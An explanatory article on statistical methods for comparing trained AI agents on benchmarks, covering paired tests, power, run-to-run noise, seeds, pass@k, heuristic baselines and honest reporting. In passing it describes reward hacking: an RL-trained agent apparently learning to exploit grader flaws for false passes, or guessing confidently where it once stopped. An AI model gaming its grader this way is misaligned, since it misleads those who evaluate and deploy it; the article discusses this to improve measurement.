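With 16 discordant tasks, B would have had to win at least 13, a lead of 10 tasks or 17 points, to bring p below the conventional 0.05. For the same pass counts, p depends on how many tasks the agents disagreed on. If A had passed no task that B failed, the 6-task lead would have been a 6–0 split, with p = 0.03. If the agents had disagreed as often as the counts in the three tiers allow, the split would have been 22–16, with p about 0.42. (A more even split was impossible because A passed 13 of the 20 new instances and B passed 17, so they passed at least 10 of the same ones.) A reader can't run this test on a paper that reports only the two scores, because it requires the number of tasks that each agent passed and the other failed.

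A large p-value doesn't show that the methods are equally good. By a rough normal calculation, the reported results are compatible with anything from a 3-point lead for A to a 23-point lead for B. After the audit, the range is from a 7-point lead for A to a 14-point lead for B.

The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues suggest for comparing two separate scores gives B's agent about an 86% chance of having the higher pass rate from the reported scores, and a 64% chance from the audited ones. This calculation ignores the pairing and assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand.

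When a paper doesn't publish results for each task, readers can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference between two similar models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a score near 50% on 60 tasks, this is 6.5 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 13 points at the start of this section. The paired results of A and B also give a standard error of 6.5 points.

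When success rates are very low, a difference of a few tasks can make one model's rate twice another's. Of the 106 tasks in *SaaS-Bench*, a business software benchmark by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.4 fully completed 4 (3.8%) and the newer GPT-5.5 completed 2 (1.9%). Even if GPT-5.4 also completed both of GPT-5.5's tasks, which is the most favourable case for GPT-5.4, the exact test gives p = 0.5. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 leads by 43.8 to 37.0.

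### How many tasks would be enough?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose B's true lead is 10 points, and the agents disagree on 26.7% of tasks, as they did in the reported results. With 60 tasks, the exact test would give p below 0.05 only about one time in four. When it did, the measured lead would usually be well above 10 points, because a smaller lead rarely passes the test. A team that publishes only significant results from small benchmarks will therefore tend to exaggerate its gains.

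To plan a larger test, let d be the share of discordant tasks and δ the true gap. The number of tasks that gives 80% power is approximately

n = 7.85·(d − δ²)/δ²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With d = 0.267 and δ = 0.10, n is about 200.

If the agents attempt different tasks, the differences in difficulty no longer cancel out. Each agent then needs

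n = 7.85·[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/δ²

tasks. With pass rates of 43.3% and 53.3%, that is about 390 per agent, or 780 tasks in total.

| True gap | Tasks if both agents attempt the same ones | Tasks per agent if they attempt different ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 830 | 1,560 |
| 10 points | 200 | 390 |
| 15 points | 85 | 170 |
| 20 points | 45 | 95 |

The table holds the disagreement rate and the average pass rate constant. The exact test needs somewhat more tasks than these formulas give, especially in the bottom row.

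Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. After the audit, B leads by 3.3 points and the agents disagree on 10 of 60 tasks. If those were the true values, the team would need almost 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

Small benchmarks can still reveal large differences. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared Mingbird, a scaffold they had built for small models, with another scaffold, goose, on 18 tasks using four models. After correcting for the four tests, they found that Mingbird's lead was significant with the smallest and largest models. For the other two, 18 tasks were too few to tell whether the measured lead was real.

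### Ties at the top of leaderboards

Leaderboards rank agents whose scores are much closer than 10 points. Dong and colleagues applied the tiers described earlier to the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, all ten fell into a single tier. On OSWorld-Verified, where only seven of the ten had published results for each task, the top two formed a tier above the rest. No agent differed significantly from its neighbour on any of the three leaderboards.

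On SWE-bench Verified, the test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 6.3 points. The top ten spans 3.6 points, and the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 1.4 points. If two neighbours had different results on 10% of tasks, reliably detecting a 1.4-point gap would take about 4,000 tasks, eight times as many as the benchmark has.

The test can separate agents that are further apart. When Dong and colleagues picked ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart, it put each in its own tier. In September 2024, when the top ten spanned 19.2 points, it separated them into three tiers. The tied agents also still have tasks left to solve. Each of today's top ten solves 76% to 80% of the benchmark, and together they solve 91%.

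The ranking is so uncertain partly because the best agents mostly pass and fail the same tasks. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail the same 51, so any two of them can disagree on at most 164. The paper recommends that benchmark maintainers judge new tasks by how many disagreements between agents they add. It also cautions that agents in the same tier may still differ in ability.

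### Running the same tasks again

The runs that Jarmak cites come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between the best and worst of each configuration's ten scores, so two single runs would usually differ by less. The standard deviation of a single score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the difference between two runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent is weak evidence of progress.

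Runs still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and the whole directory in the other. In the first run, it put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second run succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many times each agent must run the whole benchmark. If σ is the standard deviation of a single score and Δ the gap to detect, 80% power requires

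n = 2·(2.8·σ/Δ)²

runs of each agent. With σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs and a 1-point gap takes 36.

This calculation treats σ as known and holds the 500 tasks and the trained models fixed. It can show that one agent is better than another on those 500 tasks, but it doesn't account for the chance that the other agent would have done better on different tasks or with another training run.

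The omission matters more on a small benchmark. If A and B vary as much per task as the agents in the study, a single score on 60 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points from run to run. By the formula, three runs of each agent are then enough to detect a 10-point gap. Those runs would give a fairly reliable answer for these 60 tasks. But suppose B's true advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, so that B is far better at some and worse at others. The choice of tasks alone would then leave a standard error of 3.9 points in the measured gap, however many times the team repeated the runs.

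Repeated attempts can still help a great deal, because similar models tend to do poorly on the same tasks. Comparing two models task by task, known as pairing, therefore cancels most of the variation in difficulty. This leaves largely run-to-run noise, which averaging repeated attempts reduces. Wang shows this for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With scores near 50%, two models must differ by about 11 points to reach p = 0.05 if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one attempt per problem. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

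A team that repeats its runs should average the attempts at each task before comparing agents. If A and B attempted the 60 tasks five times each, the team would compare A's 60 averages with B's. Treating the results as 300 independent tasks would make the interval too narrow.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They tested six combinations of scaffold and model, with 52 runs each. Identical runs of a typical combination differed more than the averages of the six combinations did. With only three runs of each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that a team would need 39 to 113 runs of each scaffold to tell them apart reliably. Even that many runs would show only which scaffold was better at this one task.

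### Passing once or passing every time

Repeated attempts also let a team estimate pass@k and pass^k. Suppose an agent attempts a task m times and passes c of them. If we pick k of those attempts at random, the chance that at least one passed is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

and the chance that all k passed is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

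For example, if an agent passes 3 of 5 attempts at the Harrow Paper bill, there are 10 ways to choose two attempts. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Squaring the pass rate of 0.6 would give 0.36 for pass^2. This method overestimates pass^2 on average because it allows the same attempt to count twice.

A team can't work out pass@5 or pass^5 from the average pass rate alone. In one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If its chance of passing were 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would be about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

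For the same reason, two methods can swap places in the ranking. Suppose A's agent would pass 24 of the 60 tasks every time, another 10 tasks 20% of the time, and the rest never, while B's agent would pass 12 every time, another 40 half the time, and the rest never. On average, A's agent would pass 26 tasks and B's would pass 32, the same as their reported counts.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
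|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| pass@3 | 48.1% | 78.3% |
| pass^3 | 40.1% | 28.3% |

B leads by 30 points on pass@3, which requires one success in three attempts, and A leads by 12 on pass^3, which requires all three to succeed. If a bookkeeper checks each bill and can ask the agent to try again, pass@3 is closer to what the company will experience. Pass^3 is more relevant if the agent enters similar bills every night and nobody checks them.

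Grader errors inflate pass@k more than pass@1 because each extra attempt is another chance for wrong work to pass. In the audit, the grader passed 15.2% of B's failures. If each failed attempt had that chance independently, an agent that failed a task three times would still have a 39% chance of being recorded as passing it at least once.

### One training run per method

The team trained only one agent with each method. Even if a test on thousands of tasks showed that B's agent was better than A's, the result would apply only to those two agents. That is enough for a company choosing between them. But a claim that reinforcement learning trains better agents than supervised fine-tuning also covers the agents that each method would have produced with other seeds.

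Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times with different seeds and got substantially different results, according to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka. The size of the seed's effect varies between benchmarks. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one set of questions, the paired models differed significantly more often than equally good models would by chance, and on another set less often.

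Suppose agents trained with the same method but different seeds have true success rates with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a team trains one agent per method, the gap between two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, even with unlimited test tasks. A gap of 10 points or more would occur about 8% of the time. The team can't tell whether 4 points is right for its own methods, because measuring the effect of the seed requires training more than one agent with the same method.

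Several seeds provide that information, and averaging over them reduces the effect of a lucky one. If the measured standard deviation across seeds were 4 points for each method, the averages would have to differ by about 17 points to pass a standard t-test with two seeds per method, 9 with three and 6 with five. The threshold is so high with two seeds because two scores give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises used five seeds for each reward, which is one reason the interval around its difference of 0.2 points was narrow.

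Seeds may matter especially for method B, because during reinforcement learning an agent may find a flaw in the grader with one seed and miss it with another. The five false passes in the audit all come from a single training run, so the team can't tell whether reinforcement learning usually produces them or this agent was unusual. The team would have to audit agents trained with several seeds to find out.

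The team should report results for every seed. Reporting only the best seed would inflate the score, just as choosing the best checkpoint would. Extra seeds don't replace extra tasks. If five agents per method all attempt the same 60 tasks, the comparison still depends on which 60 tasks the team chose.

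## How should a gain be reported against a heuristic baseline?

Researchers should report a gain over a heuristic baseline as a difference on the same tasks, with an interval, after checking both systems' passes in the same way. They should also say what the baseline can do. In the invented comparison, B leads the script H by 14 tasks as reported and by 9 after the audit. Neither figure measures how much reinforcement learning contributed, because H contains no language model and part of B's lead may come from abilities the model had before training.

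### What each baseline isolates

| Baseline | On the office tasks | What a lead over it is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | Ends the run without opening the software | The grader gives the passes away |
| Scripted heuristic | H copies labelled values into the fields with the most similar names | The tasks need no learning |
| Untrained model in a good scaffold | The starting model works with clear instructions and the same tools | The model could already do the tasks |
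| Same model with equal compute | The starting model attempts each task several times and keeps one result | More attempts would have helped as much as training |

The do-nothing agent's score shows what share of tasks can be passed without taking any action. Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so a score of 45% there is only 7 points higher. That difference is not the agent's real success rate, however, because an agent that acts can fail tasks that an idle one passes.

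After the audit, B has 27 true passes. The script H also passes 14 of those tasks, so about half of B's successes are on tasks that a fixed rule can handle without a language model. H passes another 4 tasks that B fails.

Measuring what training added requires a comparison with the untrained model, whose instructions should be as good as the team can make them. Mehta and Chen compared their trained models with the untrained one on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. On AutomationBench, the untrained model never opened the email inbox or the chat application in 74.3% of tasks. After training on tool use, that share fell to 41.2%. A natural baseline to add would be the untrained model with one extra instruction, to search the inbox and chat before acting. If that instruction produced most of the 12.7-point gain, a company could skip the training.

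A comparison at equal compute gives the untrained model extra attempts that together use as much compute as training did. Training uses compute once, while extra attempts use it on every task, so a report of the comparison has to state how many tasks the agent will perform.

### When a simple rival is unfair

A script tuned on the test tasks is an unfair baseline. If the team read all 60 tasks and added a special case to H for each, H could pass all of them and still fail on next month's bills. The person who writes H should see only the training tasks, and H should not change once testing begins. A script can also be too weak a baseline, so the team should report how long someone spent on it.

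Other baselines are unfair because nobody could deploy them. Suppose the untrained model enters each bill five times, and the benchmark's grader picks an attempt that passes. This is pass@5, and a company couldn't do the same because it has no grader with the right answers. A fair version could save the entry that most of the attempts produce. It would need five copies of the accounts software, because each attempt changes the records.

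A heuristic baseline can expose a weak benchmark even if nobody would deploy it. The script that scored 96.8 out of 100 on ComtradeBench showed that a high score there didn't require a language model.

The instructions given to two methods can also differ in how much expert knowledge they contain. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to improve them. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The system reached its published result in all three runs with its default instructions, which contain expert hints, but in only one of three with minimal instructions. Three runs are few, but a researcher who gave such hints to only one of two methods could easily mistake their effect for an advantage of that method.

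### Simple rivals that matched training

In question answering, a simple statistical rule has matched reinforcement learning. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a right answer to a factual question earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering scored better on average than "I don't know" only if the model was right more than half the time. One version of the training used an answer key as the grader.

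For comparison, they left the model unchanged and fitted a logistic regression on its internal activations to predict whether its usual answer would be right. This baseline gave the usual answer if the predicted chance of being right was at least one half and said "I don't know" otherwise. Both methods learned from the same 750 questions. PopQA and TriviaQA in the table below are sets of factual questions.

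| Reward on new questions (0 to 100) | Untrained model | Reinforcement learning with the answer key | Untrained model with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 65.3 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 63.3 | 69.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 80.7 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 78.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

The two methods differ by at most 0.3 points. A paper that compared reinforcement learning only with the untrained model would have reported real gains of 2 to 6 points, and readers might have assumed that changing the model's weights was necessary.

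The rule had the advantage of learning from labels that a second check had corrected, while reinforcement learning relied on the answer key alone. On PopQA and TriviaQA, the key marked 4% to 13% of right answers as wrong. On a third set, NQ-open, it marked 37% to 39% as wrong, and there the rule scored four to six points higher than reinforcement learning. Better labels may explain much of that larger gap.

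The rule learns from labelled examples, so it isn't strictly a heuristic baseline. It also decides only whether to answer each question, while an agent that enters a bill makes many decisions, each of which changes what it sees next. The result therefore doesn't show that a regression could replace B's training.

Yue and Vance also tried a rule that needs no labels. It takes 32 answers per question from the untrained model and says "I don't know" on the questions where the answers agree least, abstaining exactly as often as the trained model does. The model trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average, so training didn't improve the choice of when to answer. But the trained model needs only one answer per question, which saves a great deal of computation. That saving is the main benefit of training, and a report that gave only the scores would omit it.

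Simple baselines have also done well against automated search. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, Gideoni and colleagues asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an automated search method, on four problems, and a variant that showed the model some earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the expense, so a second run might have changed some of these results.

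The same study compared scaffolds on questions from AIME, a mathematics contest. A hand-made scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer beat every scaffold found by automated searches. The searches had chosen their winners using three noisy evaluations of each scaffold, and the winners' scores fell over ten evaluations. The searches had selected partly for luck, as happens when a team keeps the best of several checkpoints.

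### Changing the scaffold or training the model

The travel-planning experiments by Tian and colleagues allow a comparison of the two kinds of improvement. The table gives scores on the 72 held-out tasks.

| Held-out score (0 to 1) | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.442 |
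| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 0.454 | 0.449 |

For the smaller model, fine-tuning alone added 0.126 and the scaffold alone added 0.133. Together they added 0.215, so each contributed something the other did not. For the larger model, either change alone brought the score to about 0.45, and combining them did not raise it further.

To check whether the content of the training runs mattered, the team trained the 9B model again with the same recipe but shuffled the model's outputs among the examples. This control scored 0.227 below the untrained model on the held-out tasks, so the gain didn't come merely from training on similar text.

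The result was different on WebArena-Lite, a web-browsing benchmark. The improved scaffold raised the 9B model's score on 117 test tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. Two fine-tuned versions scored 0.216 and 0.231 in the original scaffold, within noise of the untrained model's 0.256. Most of the scaffold's improvement on the development tasks had come from showing the model its two most recent web pages instead of one. The fine-tuned versions were trained on runs with two pages, which didn't help them in the original scaffold, which showed only one.

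Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their scaffold search with repeated attempts using the same compute. Wang and colleagues made that comparison for other methods. Repeated attempts did at least as well on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but revising the scaffold for each game did better on ARC-AGI-3 and on a second set of games, EdgeBench, where the margin was 11%. Because the result varies by benchmark, a team has to run an equal-compute baseline to know whether its method beats repeated attempts.

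### Baselines that score lower than they should

A trained model can appear to improve because the team measured the untrained model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported scores for the untrained models that were well below those in the models' official releases or in independent standardized tests. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the untrained model's official or independent score.

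They suggest several causes. The prompt may have used the wrong format, or the program that reads the answers may have missed correct ones. The team may have used an unsuitable temperature, cut off long answers, or given no worked examples. Training against the same test setup can fix some of these problems without improving the model's reasoning, just as B's agent could learn to write "412.50" without getting better at bookkeeping.

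The paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that training a model with random rewards raised its score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so something other than feedback on correctness must explain the 21.4-point gain. The model may, for example, have learned the expected answer format.

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and had to guess why they differed when papers gave few details. Some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models were given none. They concede that this isn't fully fair but argue that training should at least beat an improvement that needs no training. That argument is strong if the claim is that training taught the model to reason, but weaker if the aim was a model that works without examples.

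*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists three other ways to overstate such gains. The trained model may have a larger budget at test time than the baseline, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or training may have taught the model to answer confidently where it used to decline. For example, if the untrained agent stops because it can't find a due date and the trained agent guesses one, a pass/fail grader gives credit for a lucky guess but none for stopping.

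A weak scaffold can lower an untrained agent's score by more than the gain many papers report. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in several hand-written scaffolds on the same software problems. The model solved 147 problems in the best scaffold and between 102 and 119 in the others. A team that tested the untrained model in one of the weaker scaffolds and the trained model in the best one could report a gain of 28 to 45 problems even if training had done nothing.

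### Testing A and B against H

The exact McNemar test from the previous section also works for a script.

| Comparison | Only the agent passed | Only H passed | Agent's lead (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against H, as reported | 18 | 4 | 23 points (9 to 37) | 0.004 |
| B against H, after the audit | 13 | 4 | 15 points (2 to 28) | 0.049 |
| A against H, after the audit | 12 | 5 | 12 points (−1 to 25) | 0.14 |

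All five of B's false passes were on tasks that H failed, so removing them reduces the number of tasks that only B passed from 18 to 13. This raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.049, and the evidence goes from strong to borderline.

The team has also run two tests, which makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. If neither agent were better than H and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%, even when the tests are related, as they are here because both use H's results. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

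With two tests, B's p-value becomes 2 × 0.049, or 0.098, and A's stays at 0.14. Neither is below 0.05. If the team counted the comparison of B with A as a third test, B's p-value against H would become about 0.15.

The size of the correction depends on which tests are grouped together, and some researchers find this choice arbitrary. The grouping should depend on the claim the team wants to make. If the team wants to say that at least one of the two training methods beats the script, it has to correct for both tests. If it planned before seeing the results to test only B against H, it needs no correction. Without a plan made in advance, the team could drop A after seeing the results and say it had only meant to test B.

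The uncorrected results also don't show that reinforcement learning (B) works better than supervised fine-tuning (A). B passes only two more tasks than A, and the direct test between them gives p = 0.75. B's p-value against the script (H) is just below 0.05 and A's is not, but comparing those p-values doesn't test the difference between A and B.

### Scores relative to a baseline

Some researchers express a gain as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

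(method − baseline)/(ceiling − baseline)

The result is 0 if the method equals the baseline and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. With H as the baseline and 60 passes as the ceiling, B's reported score is (32 − 18)/(60 − 18), or 33%. After the audit, B's score falls to 9/42, or 21%, and A's is 7/42, or 17%.

Measuring gains as a share of the possible improvement can reverse their order. Mehta and Chen's coding model raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%, and their document model raised the score on GDP.pdf from 10.4% to 24.2%. The document model gained more percentage points (13.8 compared with 5.2), but the coding model achieved a larger share of the possible improvement, given a ceiling of 100% (40% compared with 15%). A reader may care about either the increase in the percentage of tasks that succeed or the share of earlier failures that was eliminated.

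The score becomes unstable when the headroom, the distance from baseline to ceiling, is small. Suppose a few tasks in each benchmark were broken and the true ceiling were 95%. The document model's score would rise from 15% to 16%, but the coding model's would rise from 40% to 64%. Small headroom also magnifies sampling error. The 95% interval for the coding model's gain is 3.3 to 7.1 points, which is 25% to 54% of the headroom even if we treat the headroom as exactly known. The document model's interval is more than three times as wide in points, but it covers only 9% to 23% of the headroom.

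The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a reported gain. For Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, Yue and Vance calculate that perfect choices about when to answer would earn 79.2 points. Reinforcement learning with the answer key earned 71.4. That is 44% of the possible improvement over the untrained model, which earned 65.3, but −37% of the possible improvement over the 32-answer rule with its best threshold, which earned 73.5. Choosing the best threshold may favour the rule slightly, but a small correction would not close the gap between these percentages.

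A team that uses a relative score should print the raw scores next to it and say where the ceiling came from. The score's uncertainty interval should account for error in the baseline as well as the method, since the baseline appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the ceiling is only a few tasks above the baseline, the raw counts are more informative.

### What to report

The table below lists the information readers need and what the team in the invented comparison would write for each item. The costs, the grader's version number, the choice of checkpoint and the analysis plan are also invented and appear here for the first time.

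| Information | The invented comparison |
|---|---|
| Passes by tier after the audit, 20 tasks each | H: 9, 6, 3. A: 12, 8, 5. B: 13, 9, 5 |
| Paired differences | B − A: 3 points (−7 to 14). B − H: 15 (2 to 28). A − H: 12 (−1 to 25) |
| Audit of every system | All 60 runs each. False passes: H 0, A 1, B 5. No false negatives |
| Graded fraction | 60 of 60 for each system |
| Grader version | 1.0, with verdicts corrected by the audit |
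| Attempts and seeds | One attempt per task, one training run per method |
| Cost | Training: A £500, B £8,000. H took one day to write |
| Selection steps | Last checkpoint of each agent, with no choice based on test scores |
| Planned analyses | B against A, then each agent against H. Differences between tiers are exploratory |

The graded fraction guards against failures like the one on HAL, and the grader's version allows others to repeat the scoring after a correction.

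The results table should include seeds because they can affect scores more than the method does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Scores varied more between these runs than with any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, so one run may be enough to show which language a model reasons in, though far from enough to compare scores.

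A report should state what its cost figures include. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports the cost per task of its improved scaffolds but excludes the one-time cost of finding them. *HarnessForge* (2026) gives each search method a budget of test runs and doesn't count the GPT-5.5 calls that propose the changes. It excludes these calls for every method that uses such a model, so the comparison among them is consistent, but readers need the total cost to judge whether any search is worth paying for.

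Including the total cost changes the practical advice for the invented agents. Suppose B's audited lead of 3.3 points were real and each failed bill cost £5 to correct. B would save about 17p per bill compared with A, so it would need to process 45,000 bills to recover its extra £7,500 in training costs.

Separating planned from exploratory analyses helps readers know which p-values to take at face value. In a study of short Python exercises, Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and labels each claim as planned or exploratory. If the team had looked at all three tiers and then reported the one with the largest gap, the ordinary p-value for that tier would be too low.

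### The same result written twice

A paper could summarize the invented comparison in one misleading sentence:

> Reinforcement learning raises success on office tasks to 53.3%, ten points above supervised fine-tuning and far above a scripted baseline (p = 0.004).

Every number in the sentence matches the grader's output. But the p-value applies only to the comparison with the script, and someone reading quickly will think it covers the ten points as well. "Raises" implies a comparison with the untrained model, which the team never tested. The sentence also omits the false passes and attributes the result of one training run to reinforcement learning in general.

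An honest version takes a paragraph:

> We ran two agents, one per training method, and a script once on each of 60 held-out office tasks. The grader passed 32 runs by agent B (reinforcement learning), 26 by agent A (supervised fine-tuning) and 18 by the script. We checked all 180 runs and found five false passes for B, one for A and none for the script, which leaves 27, 25 and 18. B led A by 3 percentage points (95% interval −7 to 14, p = 0.75), so we can't tell which agent is better. Both passed 5 of 20 tasks in the new application. B led the script by 15 points (2 to 28) and A led it by 12 (−1 to 25). After Holm's correction for these two comparisons, the p-values are 0.098 and 0.14, so the evidence that the agents beat the script is suggestive but not conclusive. We did not test the untrained model, so we don't know how much either agent gained from training. We trained only once with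 each method, and another seed might change the order. Training cost £500 for A and £8,000 for B.

The result in the honest paragraph is less exciting, but a company could act on it because it shows that the cheaper agent may be just as good and that a script already handles 30% of the tasks.

### If full reporting costs too much

For long tasks or large models, few teams can afford several training runs, four baselines and a complete audit. But they can still report most of the items in the table above, because they already have the information. The evaluation harness has recorded which tasks each system passed, how many runs the grader judged and which version of the grader it used, and the team knows how it chose its checkpoints.

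The most valuable thing a paper can publish with little extra work is a results file with one row per task and one column per system. Readers can use it to count the discordant tasks and run the paired test themselves. A company that wants to keep its tasks secret can replace the task names with numbers. Chandak and colleagues similarly ask authors to publish the model's individual outputs and trained weights so that others can find scoring errors.

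The do-nothing agent and the script take almost no compute to run. Testing the untrained model takes about as much compute as testing one more agent and requires no training. If that is too much, the team can test it on a random subset of the tasks and compare all systems on that subset.

Auditing all 76 reported passes from the three systems would take one person a little over six hours, at five minutes each. The team could start with the passes on the 16 tasks where A and B disagree, which would take 80 minutes. In this example, that would have found all six false passes. It could miss a task that both agents were reported to pass but only one completed, so the team should say that it checked only the disagreements.

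Extra training runs and equal-compute baselines are expensive, so a small team may have to omit them. It can then limit its claim to the two agents instead of the two methods.

A minimum report therefore contains the row-per-task file and the scores of the do-nothing agent, the script and the untrained model. It also contains a check of the passes on which the agents disagree and a sentence on what the team didn't test. Producing this report for the invented comparison would take about two days, including the day spent writing H.
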